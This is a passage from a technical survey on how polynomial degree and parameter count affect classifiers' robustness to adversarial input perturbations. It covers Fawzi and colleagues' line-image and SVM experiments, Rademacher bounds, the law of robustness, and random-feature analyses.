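With δ = 0.1, this is about 1.17 for one feature, 0.36 for 10 features and 10.2 for 1,000. The clean risk falls from 1 to 0.1 to 0.001. Extra features therefore improve robustness at first, as long as better prediction outweighs the larger attack surface. With 1,000 features, the model's risk under attack is about ten times that of always predicting zero. Overfitting is not the cause, because these weights do not come from a training sample.

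The adversarial risk grows because each feature shrinks as m increases while the adversary's budget stays at 0.1. If every feature instead has mean y and variance 1, the weights are 1/m, and the adversarial risk falls towards δ² = 0.01. It also falls towards 0.01 in the original construction if δ limits the ℓ2 length of the perturbation. The adversary in this problem controls m separate inputs, whereas a polynomial expansion adds no new inputs. The construction explains why a linear model can be fragile, but it does not show that raising the polynomial degree makes one fragile.

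### Vertical and horizontal lines

A simple classifier may have to use a weak signal because it cannot represent the strong one. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) illustrates this with square images of d pixels. Each image in class +1 contains one vertical line, and each image in class −1 contains one horizontal line. Line pixels start at 1 and background pixels at 0, then a small amount a is added to every pixel in class +1 and subtracted from every pixel in class −1.

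A person would sort these images by the direction of the line, but a linear classifier cannot. Averaged over all positions of the line, the vertical images form a uniform grey square, and so do the horizontal ones. The two squares differ only in brightness. When a = 0 they are identical, and no linear classifier can separate the classes. When a is positive, the linear score

f(x) = (x1 + … + xd)/√d − 1

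equals √d·a for every vertical image and −√d·a for every horizontal one. Its clean error is zero. Its weight vector has length 1, so the minimal ℓ2 perturbation is √d·a for every image. With a = 0.1/√d, that is 0.1 for images of any size, and no linear classifier with zero error has a larger average.

A degree-2 classifier can use the direction of the line. For a 2×2 image with x1 and x2 in the left column and x3 and x4 in the right, Fawzi and colleagues use the score

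x1x2 + x3x4 − x1x3 − x2x4 = (x1 − x4)(x2 − x3).

Each bracket is the difference between two diagonally opposite pixels, so the brightness a cancels. The score is 1 for vertical lines and −1 for horizontal ones. To flip the label of a vertical line in the left column, the adversary has to make one difference zero, for instance by lowering x2 by 0.5 and raising x3 by 0.5. The smallest perturbation that does this has length 1/√2 ≈ 0.71, seven times the linear classifier's 0.1. The resulting image is halfway between a vertical and a horizontal line.

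Fawzi and colleagues work out only the 2×2 case, but the idea extends to larger images. A quadratic classifier can subtract the sum of the squared row totals from the sum of the squared column totals, which again cancels the brightness. For 5×5 images, its minimal perturbation is √2, or about 1.41, compared with 0.1 for the best linear classifier.

The degree-2 features also include x itself, so a degree-2 classifier could still use brightness, but a penalty on large weights favours using the direction of the line. The quadratic score needs a weight vector of length 2 to give every 2×2 image a score with the correct sign and a magnitude of at least 1. The brightness score needs one of length 10 when a = 0.05, even without counting the offset.

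### Distinguishability

The distance between the class means measures how well a linear classifier can tell the classes apart. Fawzi and colleagues call such a quantity a distinguishability measure, and use it to limit the average minimal perturbation of every linear classifier, however it was trained. For equally common classes and a score with no offset, the average is at most

½‖μ1 − μ−1‖2 + 2MR,

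where μ1 and μ−1 are the class means, M is the greatest length of any input and R is the clean error. The error term is necessary because an inaccurate classifier can be very robust. One that always gives the same answer has no boundary at all.

For quadratic scores of the form xᵀAx, the second moments replace the means. Let C1 be the matrix whose entries are the averages of xixj in class +1, and let C−1 be the same for class −1. Their distinguishability is the nuclear norm ‖C1 − C−1‖*, which is the sum of the singular values of the difference. For equally common classes, the average minimal perturbation is at most

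2√(½K‖C1 − C−1‖* + 2KM²R),

where K limits how unequal the largest positive and negative eigenvalues of A can be. (The theorem is printed with M in place of M², but its proof needs the square.) The square root appears because a quadratic score can change with the square of the distance moved. To reach the boundary from a positive score f(x), it is enough to move √(f(x)/ν) in the direction where the score curves down most, if −ν is the eigenvalue in that direction.

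For 2×2 line images with a = 0.05, the linear limit is 0.1, and the brightness classifier reaches it. The quadratic limit with K = 1 is 2.19, about three times what the quadratic classifier achieves. The linear limit is more informative because a small limit proves that every accurate classifier of that kind is fragile, while a large limit shows only that a robust one might exist.

### Experiments with support vector machines

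Fawzi and colleagues then compared five support vector machines on real images. The linear one computes the score w·x + b. The quadratic and cubic ones use polynomial kernels of degree 2 and 3. The other two use a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, so the score is a weighted sum of bumps centred on training examples. The parameter σ² sets the width of the bumps, and narrower bumps make the classifier more flexible.

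One task was to tell 4s from 5s in MNIST, with 2,000 training and 1,000 test images and small random shifts of the digits. The other was to tell aeroplanes from cars in CIFAR-10, with 1,000 training and 1,000 test images. All images had unit ℓ2 length, and cross-validation set the regularization strength. The perturbation columns show the average ℓ2 length of the smallest perturbation found that flips a label, and the average length at which random perturbations flip it 1% of the time.

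| Task and classifier | Training error | Clean error | Adversarial perturbation | Random perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, linear | 4.8% | 7.0% | 0.08 | 0.97 |
| Digits, quadratic | 0% | 1.0% | 0.19 | 2.15 |
| Digits, cubic | 0% | 0.6% | 0.24 | 2.51 |
| Digits, RBF, σ² = 1 | 0% | 1.1% | 0.16 | – |
| Digits, RBF, σ² = 0.1 | 0% | 0.5% | 0.32 | – |
| Photographs, linear | 14.5% | 21.3% | 0.04 | 0.94 |
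| Photographs, quadratic | 4.2% | 15.3% | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| Photographs, cubic | 4.0% | 15.0% | 0.04 | 0.89 |
| Photographs, RBF, σ² = 1 | 7.6% | 16.0% | 0.04 | – |
| Photographs, RBF, σ² = 0.1 | 0% | 13.1% | 0.06 | – |

On the digits, a higher degree improved both accuracy and robustness. A cubic kernel on 784 pixels corresponds to about 81 million features for 2,000 examples, yet the perturbation needed to change the cubic classifier's label was three times as large as for the linear classifier. The generalization gap also shrank, from 2.2 percentage points to 0.6. Across all five classifiers, a larger gap was associated with greater vulnerability, but a higher degree reduced both.

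On the photographs, the quadratic and cubic classifiers were clearly more accurate than the linear one but no more robust. The narrow RBF classifier had both the largest generalization gap, 13.1 points, and the longest adversarial perturbation, 0.06, so the link between overfitting and vulnerability found on the digits did not hold here. All five classifiers were fragile on the photographs, where the average distance from a training image to the nearest one of the other class was 0.39, compared with 0.72 for the digits.

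These measurements have two weaknesses. Fawzi and colleagues attacked training images, where a flexible classifier's scores may be unusually large. Their search can also miss the smallest perturbation, and so could make the RBF classifiers look more robust than they are.

Random perturbations had to be much longer than adversarial ones, because only the part of a perturbation that points along w changes a linear score. For a random perturbation, that part is typically 1/√d of the total length. Under a Gaussian approximation, the random perturbations in the table should be √d/2.33 times as long as the adversarial ones, which is 12 times for the digits and 24 times for the photographs. The measured ratios for the linear classifiers are about the same. Fawzi and colleagues omitted this measurement for the RBF classifiers, which can confine one class to small pockets that random noise almost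 never reaches.

Newer experiments also favour flexible kernels. In *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) compared kernel classifiers with neural networks on several image collections, without adversarial training. The kernel classifiers lost accuracy more slowly as the perturbation budget grew, and in some tasks with many classes their accuracy was up to 40 percentage points higher. Many of the kernels can be approximated with random features, and adding more random features made the classifiers more robust, except when a Laplacian kernel was trained with squared loss. An earlier study by Wang found Gaussian-kernel support vector machines fragile, but Yadav and colleagues found them robust when properly tuned. They tested Gaussian, Laplacian and related kernels but no polynomial ones, so the digit and photograph results remain more direct evidence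 about polynomial degree.

### When robustness requires a more complex classifier

*Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (Nakkiran, 2019) gives several tasks besides the line task in which every classifier from a simple family is vulnerable to ℓ∞ attacks, while a more complex classifier is robust. In some of these tasks, the robust classifier has to be exponentially more complex. Among the simple classifiers, the more accurate ones are also less robust, even though this tradeoff is not inherent to the task.

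Adding a few polynomial degrees to a linear classifier may not make it robust. *Feature Purification* (2020) studies data that contains many weak disturbances and a few strong hidden features that determine the label. A robust classifier passes each hidden feature on only if its size exceeds a threshold, so small perturbations have no effect. Rectified linear units can do this because they output zero below a threshold. No linear classifier is robust on this data, and Markov's inequality implies that a low-degree polynomial must stay close to a linear function. A polynomial needs a high degree to imitate the threshold by staying nearly flat around zero and then rising steeply.

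In *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) prove that, with no limit on complexity, a classifier trained for robustness at budget ε can stay within a distance of order √ε of the most accurate classifier, or of order ε if the most accurate classifier is smooth enough. A classifier with enough capacity can therefore become robust while losing only a limited amount of accuracy, which the simple families in Nakkiran's examples cannot do.

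### Vulnerability with unlimited data

More capacity can also increase sensitivity when unlimited training data rules out overfitting. Dohmatob and Bietti (2022), in *On the (Non-)Robustness of Two-Layer Neural Networks in Different Learning Regimes*, study a network that learns a quadratic function xᵀBx, minus its average, from unlimited noiseless examples with Gaussian inputs. The network has m hidden units that square their inputs. After training, it has learned only the m largest eigenvalues of B.

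Dohmatob and Bietti measure the test error as a share of the target's variance. They measure sensitivity by the average squared length of the gradient, as a share of the target's. In the limit of many inputs and hidden units,

test error + sensitivity = 1.

If B has equal eigenvalues and the network has 40% as many hidden units as inputs, the test error is 0.6 and the sensitivity is 0.4. With as many hidden units as inputs, the test error is 0 and the sensitivity is 1. The error and sensitivity add up to 1 in both cases because the average squared gradient of a centred quadratic function of Gaussian inputs is twice its variance, so a network that learns a given share of the variance also takes on that share of the sensitivity.

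This sensitivity never exceeds that of the true function, so it is not a defect of the network. It also cannot be overfitting. A network that always predicts zero has the lowest possible sensitivity but has learned nothing. Consistent attacks exclude perturbations that change the true score, so a network that has learned the target perfectly would make no errors under them.

The true function's degree also matters. *A Fundamental Accuracy—Robustness Trade-off in Regression and Classification* (Bahmani, 2025) starts from the observation that if f(x) and f(x + δ) are far apart, they cannot both be close to the same label y. With risk measured as half the squared error, the clean and adversarial risks therefore sum to at least one sixth of the largest squared change in f within the perturbation budget, averaged over inputs. This holds for every predictor, however much training data it had.

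Bahmani applies the bound to polynomial ridge functions, which have the form (θ·x)^k and so vary in only one direction. For k = 1, uncorrelated inputs with variance 1 and ℓ2 attacks, a predictor cannot be both accurate and robust once ε is much larger than σ/‖θ‖2, where σ is the standard deviation of the label noise. Bahmani is inconsistent about higher degrees, suggesting in the introduction that robustness deteriorates as k increases, but finding in the discussion of the final bound that the limit on ε is stricter for smaller k.

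A direct calculation for Gaussian inputs supports the claim in the introduction. To first order, an attack of length ε typically shifts a true function of degree k by εk/√(2k − 1) times the function's typical size. If that size is ten times the noise, the shift equals the noise at ε = 0.1 for degree 1 and at ε = 0.06 for degree 5. Bahmani's bound suggests the opposite, probably because its constants become looser as the degree rises.

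These results are about regression and need not carry over to classification. In classification, all odd values of k give the same boundary, as with x and x⁵, and therefore the same adversarial error. Bahmani proves that a classifier's clean and adversarial errors add up to at least the share of inputs within ε of its boundary, regardless of how steeply the score changes there.

### When a higher degree should help or hurt

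If a classifier labels two inputs from different classes correctly, its boundary must cross the line segment between them. Their minimal perturbations therefore add up to at most the distance between the inputs. In the 2×2 line task with a = 0.05, a vertical and a horizontal image are 1.43 apart, so no classifier with zero error can have an average minimal perturbation above 0.714. The best linear classifier reaches an average of 0.1 and the quadratic one 0.707.

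A higher degree should help in tasks like this, where the class means nearly coincide but products of the inputs differ strongly between the classes. The linear classifier is then far less robust than the data allow. The higher degree helps only if training also makes the classifier use the stronger signal, as a penalty on large weights does for the line images. This can fail, as it did for the photographs, where degrees 2 and 3 brought no improvement even though more robust classifiers are possible.

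Raising the polynomial degree cannot improve robustness when a linear classifier is already as robust as the data allow. In Tanay and Griffin's task with black and white half-images, two images from different classes with the same left half are about 70.7 apart. The linear boundary lies midway between them, about 35 from each. A more flexible classifier that separates the two images can match that average distance but not exceed it.

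In such a task, the extra features are likely to hurt if training uses them to fit wrong labels or lets the score oscillate near the data. This can happen even when the best classifier is linear. Lange and Vasilyan note that the fastest known general method for learning a linear rule from imperfectly labelled data fits a high-degree polynomial, whose boundary is not guaranteed to stay as far from the data as the linear rule's.

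## What the number of parameters says about worst-case error

A degree-3 expansion of a 784-pixel image has about 81 million features, and a linear classifier trained on them has one weight for each. Two kinds of theorem relate the number of parameters, P, to a classifier's behaviour on new or perturbed inputs, and they seem to conflict. Upper bounds on the generalization gap grow with capacity, which favours a small P, but lower bounds on the Lipschitz constant of a function that fits noisy labels fall as P grows, which favours a large one.

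The theorems don't contradict each other, because they only set bounds. With more parameters, the upper bound on the gap rises and the lower bound on steepness falls, but the actual gap need not grow and the fit need not get smoother. For example, raising the degree of a polynomial can allow both smoother and steeper functions. The smoothest exact fit never gets less smooth, because lower-degree polynomials remain available (every polynomial of degree 2 is also available at degree 3). But the steepest bounded polynomial gets steeper, by Markov's inequality.

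### Rademacher complexity

A class of functions that cannot fit random noise cannot overfit badly. Rademacher complexity measures how well a class can fit noise. Give each of the n training inputs a random sign σi, +1 or −1, and find the function in the class F whose values agree best with the signs. The complexity is the average agreement,

R(F) = (1/n) · E[max over f in F of Σ σi f(xi)],

where E is the average over the random signs. A class with only one function has complexity 0, because it agrees with random signs only by chance. A class of functions with values between −1 and 1 that can match every pattern of signs has complexity 1.

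Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018), in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, start from a standard theorem. If losses lie between 0 and 1, then with a probability of at least 1 − δ every function in the class satisfies

expected loss ≤ training loss + 2R + 3√(log(2/δ)/(2n)),

where R is the complexity of the class of losses. With 60,000 examples and 95% confidence, the last term is 0.017. The theorem also covers attacks if the largest loss within the perturbation budget replaces each ordinary loss. It then limits the gap between adversarial test loss and adversarial training loss.

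The gap between training and test accuracy can be much larger on adversarially perturbed inputs than on unperturbed ones. Yin and colleagues cite a ResNet that, after adversarial training, reached about 96% accuracy on perturbed CIFAR-10 training images but only 47% on perturbed test images.

For linear scores w·x with ‖w‖2 ≤ W, the maximum occurs when w points along the sum Σ σi xi, so it equals W times the length of that sum. Because the signs σi are random, the average squared length of the sum equals the sum of the inputs' squared lengths. If no input is longer than 1, the complexity is therefore at most W/√n, regardless of the input dimension d.

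An ℓ∞ attack lowers y·f(x) by ε‖w‖1, which adds a term to the complexity. When ‖w‖2 is at most W, ‖w‖1 can be as large as W√d, which happens when all the weights have the same size. The sum of n random signs is typically about √n in size, so after division by n the extra term is at most

εW√d/√n.

Yin and colleagues prove that this is the right size up to a constant factor, and that the adversarial complexity is never smaller than the ordinary one. When the weights are limited in ℓp norm, the factor √d becomes d^(1−1/p). At p = 1 this factor is 1, so the extra term does not depend on the dimension.

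A 28×28 image with 100 white pixels on a black background has length 10, so images like this one give an ordinary complexity of at most 10W/√n. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.25 adds at most 7W/√n, and this extra term grows with the dimension. If each image is given a border of 10,000 black pixels, its length is still 10, but the adversary can brighten the border, and the extra term rises to 26W/√n. Training might well give the border no weight, but the bound has to cover every classifier in the class, including those that use the border.

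Yin and colleagues trained linear classifiers adversarially on 1,000 MNIST images and found that an ℓ1 penalty could reduce the adversarial gap and that the gap grew with the number of inputs. They also showed that the √d factor appears for neural networks when the limit applies to the product of the layers' spectral norms (the most that each layer can stretch a vector).

A classifier with a small adversarial gap can still have a large adversarial error. For example, a classifier as fragile as the linear one for 3s and 7s has almost no gap if its adversarial error is nearly the same on training and test images.

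### Weight norms and parameter counts

Older bounds use the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a class of classifiers can label in every possible way. For linear classifiers with an offset, it equals the number of parameters. These bounds grow roughly as √(P/n), which exceeds 1 for P = 308,505 features and n = 60,000 examples, so they give no guarantee for a degree-2 classifier of images. Yin and colleagues cite a proof by Cullina and colleagues that the VC dimension of linear classifiers does not increase under attack, so it cannot explain why robust generalization is harder in practice.

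A bound based on weight norms need not depend on the number of features. With inputs of length 1 and the polynomial kernel ((x·x′ + 1)/2)^k, the kernel of an input with itself is 1, so the feature vector φ(x) has length 1 at every degree. If w has length at most W and there are n training examples, the complexity of the scores w·φ(x) is at most W/√n, both for degree 1 with 785 features and for degree 3 with 81 million.

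The size of W matters only relative to the size of the scores. Suppose y·f(x) is at least γ on every training example. With a loss that falls in a straight line from 1 at a score of zero to 0 at a score of γ, the theorem gives

clean error ≤ 2W/(γ√n) + 0.017

for 60,000 examples and 95% confidence. If γ/W is 0.1, so that every training example is at least 0.1 from the boundary in feature space, the clean error is at most about 10% at any degree. (The ratio has to be fixed before seeing the data.) For a linear classifier of 784 pixels, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.01 adds about 2 percentage points, provided that the training scores still reach γ under attack.

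Raising the degree can therefore improve the guarantee if the extra features let a shorter weight vector separate the data. This happened with the 2×2 line images, where the quadratic score needed a much shorter weight vector than the linear one. The quadratic score's feature vectors are longer, but not enough to cancel this advantage.

The adversarial theorem carries over to polynomial features less easily because the adversary controls only the 784 pixels, not the 308,505 degree-2 features directly. Treating those features as inputs would replace √784 = 28 in the theorem with √308,505 ≈ 555.

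### The law of robustness

Norm bounds apply to any function in the class, whether or not it fits the labels. A second line of work asks how smooth a function can be if it does fit them. Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj (2020), in *A law of robustness for two-layers neural networks*, study data with no pattern to learn: n inputs spread evenly at random over the unit sphere in d dimensions, with coin-flip labels. They conjecture that every network with one hidden layer of m units that fits such data has a Lipschitz constant of at least

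c√(n/m)

for some constant c. Each unit has about d weights, so about n/d units are enough to fit the labels. The conjecture implies that such a small network must have a Lipschitz constant of order √d. Reducing this to a constant would take about one unit for each training example, d times as many as fitting alone requires.

A smooth function can fit the training data exactly. In high dimensions, random points on the sphere are almost certainly more than 1 apart, unless there are exponentially many of them. The function can therefore have a separate bump at each training point, upward or downward according to the label, without being steep anywhere. Storing the bumps' locations takes about nd numbers. But the function is zero at most new inputs, so it can't classify them.

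For linear scores, the conjectured behaviour follows from a short argument. If w·x equals the label y at every training point, then each score times its label is 1, and these products add up to n. Their sum also equals w·v, where v is the sum of the vectors yx. Because the labels are random, these unit vectors mostly cancel, and v has a length of about √n. Since w·v is at most the product of the two lengths, ‖w‖2 is at least about √n. With 500 examples, the slope is therefore at least about 22.

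Bubeck and colleagues extend this argument to polynomials. For degree k, a table of sums replaces v. Each entry adds up the labels multiplied by a product of k coordinates, and random labels again keep the table small in every direction. Some coefficients of the polynomial must then be large, and a version of Markov's inequality turns large coefficients into a steep slope. Every polynomial of degree k that fits the data has a Lipschitz constant on the unit ball of at least

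ck √(n/d^(k−1)),

where ck depends only on the degree. This proves the conjecture for networks with degree-k polynomial activations when n is about d^k, close to the largest random sample that such polynomials can fit. The bound is then of order √d. It covers every classifier with polynomial features, however large its weights. But because ck is unspecified and changes with k, the formula can't be used to compare two degrees precisely.

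For even degrees, a simple polynomial nearly attains the bound:

f(x) = Σ yi (xi·x)^k.

The polynomial f(x) = Σᵢ yᵢ(xᵢ·x)^k is a kernel classifier whose coefficients are the labels. At a training point xj, its own term equals yj, because xj·xj = 1. Every other inner product is about 1/√d in magnitude, so the remaining terms add up to noise of order √(n/d^k). If n is well below d^k, the polynomial fits every label approximately.

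### Why a fit with few parameters must be steep

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, prove a much more general lower bound. For most kinds of model with P parameters, a function that fits noisy labels has a Lipschitz constant of at least about

√(nd/P),

up to constants and logarithms. A network with m hidden units has about md parameters, which gives back √(n/m).

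The proof uses a property of high-dimensional data called isoperimetry, which means that a smooth function takes nearly the same value almost everywhere. On the unit sphere in 784 dimensions, for example, the function x1 has slope 1 and ranges from −1 to 1, but its standard deviation is only 1/28. For coin-flip labels, the argument has four steps.

1. Fix one function with Lipschitz constant L before drawing any data. Because it is nearly constant, it cannot be close to +1 on a sizeable share of inputs and close to −1 on another. At least one of these sets has a probability of at most about e^(−d/L²).
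2. About half the labels are +1 and half are −1. To fit them all, roughly n/2 independent inputs must land in the unlikely set, which has a probability of about e^(−nd/L²).
3. Count the functions that the model can compute. If each parameter has a limited size and small changes to it barely matter, rounding the parameters leaves about e^P different functions, ignoring logarithms.
4. The chance that any of them fits is at most the number of functions times the chance for each, or e^(P − nd/L²). This is tiny unless L² is at least about nd/P.

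The same inequality can be read as a bound on the generalization gap. Bubeck and Sellke show that functions with P parameters and Lipschitz constant L have a Rademacher complexity of order L√(P/(nd)), or 1/√n if that is larger. A class that fits coin-flip labels must have a complexity close to 1, and setting L√(P/(nd)) equal to 1 gives the law of robustness. Capacity depends on steepness as well as the number of parameters, so a small model must be steep to fit noise, while a large one may be able to fit it smoothly.

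### The conditions

The law applies only when the labels contain noise and the training error is below the noise level. If the noise has variance σ² and the mean squared training error is at most σ² − g, the bound is (g/σ)√(nd/P). Without noise, the true function may be smooth and belong to the class, as the constant function did in the wave example. The bound also doesn't apply if training stops when the error reaches the noise level, and Bubeck and Sellke mention early stopping as a way to avoid needing a very large model.

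The size of the parameters must also be at most polynomial in n and d. Otherwise one real number could encode a list of functions in its digits. Bubeck and Sellke construct a three-layer network with a single adjustable parameter that fits at least three quarters of the labels for samples as large as 2^d/100. Its Lipschitz constant is of order d^(3/2), far below √(nd) at that sample size.

If only s weights are nonzero, s replaces P in the bound, up to a logarithmic factor. With polynomial features, an ℓ1 penalty can leave very few nonzero weights, as it did in Chang and colleagues' digit classifier. Such a penalty can narrow the generalization gap, but the sparse model would have to be steeper than a dense one to fit noisy labels.

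Bubeck and Sellke also point out that a function can fit the data even when its average squared gradient is exponentially small. The law therefore gives a lower bound on the steepest slope but no information about how many test predictions an adversary can flip.

### An illustration with 60,000 images

MNIST has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels each, so nd is about 47 million. Ignoring constants, √(nd/P) is about 245 for a linear classifier with 785 parameters and 12 for a degree-2 classifier with 308,505. These values are only illustrative, because image data might not satisfy isoperimetry and nobody knows the noise level.

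The choice of d matters a lot because images vary in far fewer independent ways than they have pixels. Bubeck and Sellke consider effective dimensions between 15 and 150 for MNIST. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2023) proves a weaker bound, √(n/P), for any data in a bounded region, without assuming isoperimetry.

| Degree | Parameters | √(nd/P), d = 784 | √(nd/P), d = 15 | √(n/P) |
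|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 785 | 245 | 34 | 8.7 |
| 2 | 308,505 | 12 | 1.7 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 80,931,145 | 0.76 | 0.11 | 0.03 |

A lower bound on the maximum slope is uninformative if it is below 1. Two points on the unit sphere are at most 2 apart, so any function that equals +1 at one and −1 at the other already has a slope of at least 1 somewhere.

The figure of 245 would apply only to a linear classifier that removed all the noise, and no linear classifier can fit 60,000 coin-flip labels. Least squares with 785 parameters removes only about 1.3% of the noise variance. With g = 0.013 and σ = 1, the bound falls from 245 to about 3.2. For inputs spread evenly over the sphere, the least-squares weight vector has a length of about d/√n, which is also 3.2. So the law is accurate here, but it describes a classifier that has small weights and barely fits the noise.

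Bubeck and Sellke compare the law with experiments by Madry and colleagues, who adversarially trained networks of different sizes on MNIST. Accuracy under attack jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about 3 million. For the range of effective dimensions that Bubeck and Sellke use, the law requires between 1 million and 10 million parameters for a smooth fit. They call the comparison highly speculative. The experiments measured test accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks, whereas the law concerns the ℓ2 slope of a function that fits its training data.

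Adding parameters cannot always make a smooth fit possible. Wu and colleagues prove that any function that fits n noisy labels in d dimensions has a Lipschitz constant of at least order n^(1/d), however many parameters it has. As a bounded region fills up, some training points with different labels must be close together. For 60,000 examples, n^(1/d) is about 1.01 in 784 dimensions but 60,000 in one dimension.

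### Networks with arbitrary weights

The original conjecture placed no limit on the weights, so the general law of robustness did not settle it. Shmalo (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Two-Layer Neural Networks with Arbitrary Weights*, proved it in July 2026, up to a logarithm, for networks with one hidden layer and a continuous piecewise-linear activation such as max(0, z). A network of this kind with m units that fits coin-flip labels has a Lipschitz constant of at least

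c√(n/(m log(Cmnd))),

where c and C are constants.

If the weights can be arbitrarily large, step 3 of the earlier proof fails, because rounding the parameters no longer leaves a finite number of functions. Shmalo counts the functions themselves instead. Each hidden unit creates a kink, a flat surface across which the slope of the score jumps. At a typical point on a kink, no other kink cancels the jump. The slope of a function with Lipschitz constant L lies between −L and L, so no jump can exceed 2L. After merging units that share a kink, the function can therefore be rewritten with bounded weights, even if the original network used huge weights that cancelled, and the four-step argument works again.

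This proof relies on kinks in the activation function, so it does not extend to smooth activations. Two smooth units with nearly identical inputs and very large opposite weights can add up to a slowly varying function, and no rewriting makes those weights small. Polynomial activations are also smooth, but a separate argument by Bubeck and colleagues covers them in the range where that argument is proved. Whether the logarithm is necessary remains open.

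### Whether training finds the smoother fit

Wu and colleagues describe extra parameters as necessary but not sufficient for a smooth fit. The minimum-norm wave classifier shows why they are not sufficient. A perfectly flat exact fit was available, but training produced one with dips.

Experiments on networks have given mixed results. Bubeck and colleagues trained networks of many sizes to memorise random labels. The largest gradient they measured at 1,000 random inputs grew roughly in proportion to √(n/m), as the conjecture predicts. With 10,000 examples and 10,000 hidden units, it stayed nearly constant as d increased, but with only 10n/d hidden units it grew in proportion to √d.

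Shmalo trained networks on 192 random points in 24 dimensions, with a penalty on steep functions, until the mean squared error fell below 0.5.

| Hidden units | Measured slope | √(n/m) |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 5.52 | 2.83 |
| 96 | 4.88 | 1.41 |
| 384 | 4.75 | 0.71 |

Using sixteen times as many units reduced √(n/m) by 75% but the measured slope by only 14%. Training may have missed a smoother fit, or none may have been available, since nobody has proved that networks of every width can attain the bound. The penalty was also only a proxy for the slope. The two experiments also measured the slope in different places. Shmalo included the training points, while the other experiment used random inputs, which can miss steep regions near those points.

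### Random features under attack

Exact calculations are possible for models that train only the last layer. *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training* (Hassani and Javanmard, 2022) studies regression with N features of the form max(0, w·x), shifted to have mean zero. Each w is a random direction that stays fixed during training. The inputs are standard Gaussian, and the target is a linear function of variance 1 plus noise of variance τ². Adversarial training minimises the worst squared error within ℓ2 distance ε of each example. As with polynomial features, the adversary changes all the features by changing x.

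They derive the exact adversarial risk in the limit where N, n and d grow in proportion. The formula requires solving an optimisation problem in only five numbers, and it agrees closely with simulations that have 100 inputs and 300 examples. With almost no attack, the risk shows double descent and is lowest with infinitely many features. Attacks change this:

- With three examples per input, no noise and a budget of up to 0.5, the risk is lowest at a finite number of features larger than n, then rises.
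- With a budget of 0.1 and at least 100 examples per input, the risk in one setting rises over the whole range of N/n.
- With a budget of 1 or more and three examples per input, the risk rises to a peak beyond N = n, then falls, but it never drops below the risk of always predicting zero.

The last case is less surprising than it sounds, because a budget of 1 can shift the true function by its own standard deviation. With τ² = 0.5, a model that matched the true function exactly would have an adversarial risk of 2.63, compared with 1.5 for one that always predicts zero. The results for small budgets are better evidence that extra features can do harm.

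In this limit, each feature behaves like half a linear projection of x plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.30. Because the target is linear, the nonlinear part of the features contributes nothing useful. The result resembles adding polynomial features to a task where a linear classifier is already as robust as the data allow. It gives no reason to expect that adding them would do harm in tasks like the line images, where the quadratic features contain the stronger signal.

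Hassani and Javanmard also explain why their result is compatible with the law of robustness. A model with few features may fit its training data badly, in which case the law does not apply and the model can still have a small Lipschitz constant. Even for exact fits, the need for nd parameters assumes that the slope must not grow with d on inputs of length 1. If perturbations of these inputs are only of size ε/√d, a slope of √d shifts the score by only ε. About n parameters then suffice, which is within the range they study.

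Vilucchio and colleagues analyze classification with hidden variables. Their feature matrix F turns d hidden variables z into p noisy features x = Fz + u, where u is independent noise. They count only consistent attacks, in which the adversary changes z without changing the true score. If p exceeds d, p − d directions in feature space carry only noise, and the adversary cannot move x along them. They show that placing weight on these directions makes a consistent attack less likely to exist, because it spreads out the scores without giving the adversary anything more to change.

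If a score has standard deviation 1 and a correlation of 0.9 with the true score, an attack that can shift it by 0.5 can flip the predicted label of 38% of inputs. Adding an independent noise term, also with standard deviation 1, that the adversary cannot change lowers this share to 28%. But the noise also flips labels on its own, which doubles the clean error from 14% to 28%. The noise therefore makes the classifier look more robust when measured by boundary error, which falls from 26% to 15%, but slightly less robust when measured by total error under attack, which rises from 41% to 43%.

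The two measures can also give different results for trained classifiers. Vilucchio and colleagues find that extra features can improve overall robustness to consistent attacks while increasing vulnerability on some subsets of inputs. They also find that these trends can reverse when the number of features is extremely large.

### What each result holds fixed

| Result | Data | Model and training | Perturbation | Effect of more parameters |
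|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues | Any | Any classifier with a limited weight norm | ℓ∞ change to the inputs | None through the count itself, but more inputs can widen the gap |
| Bubeck and Sellke | Isoperimetric inputs, noisy labels | Any fit below the noise level, with parameters of limited size | None, the bound is on the ℓ2 slope | Permits a smoother fit |
| Hassani and Javanmard | Gaussian inputs, linear target | Adversarial training of random features | ℓ2 change to the inputs | Often raises adversarial risk |
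| Vilucchio and colleagues | Gaussian hidden variables, linear rule | Ordinary or adversarial training with an ℓ2 penalty | Change to the hidden variables that keeps the true score | Depends on the measure and the number of features |

The law of robustness applies only to models that fit the labels exactly, but raising the polynomial degree can turn a model that cannot fit the noise into one that can. The law's lower bound on the slope scales with √(nd/P), which for 60,000 coin-flip labels in 784 dimensions falls from 245 at degree 1 to 12 at degree 2. But the least-squares linear classifier has a slope of only 3.2, because it leaves almost all the noise unfitted. A quadratic classifier that fits every label must have a slope of at least about 9 somewhere in the unit ball. The classifier therefore gets steeper as the degree rises, even though the lower bound falls. A ridge penalty or early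 stopping could keep the quadratic classifier from fitting the noise, and the law would then no longer imply that it is steep.

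## Experiments on logistic regression

A direct test of the hypothesis would be to train logistic regression on polynomial features of several degrees and measure clean and adversarial error at each degree. A literature search found no published study that does this. Two experiments are similar. *Classification and Adversarial examples in an Overparameterized Linear Model* measures both errors for Legendre polynomials, but with a minimum-norm interpolator and a single input. Fawzi and colleagues compared degrees 1 to 3, but for support vector machines. George Washington University's teaching page *Polynomial Logistic Regression* has students raise the degree and watch how the decision boundary and accuracy change.

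The published experiments on logistic regression and linear support vector machines vary the penalty, the starting weights or the attack used in training, and mostly keep the inputs the same. They can show whether overfitting makes a linear classifier vulnerable, but not whether polynomial features do.

### How to isolate the effect of degree

Raising the polynomial degree adds parameters, enlarges the set of functions the classifier can form, and changes how strongly a given penalty regularizes it. A useful experiment has to separate these effects.

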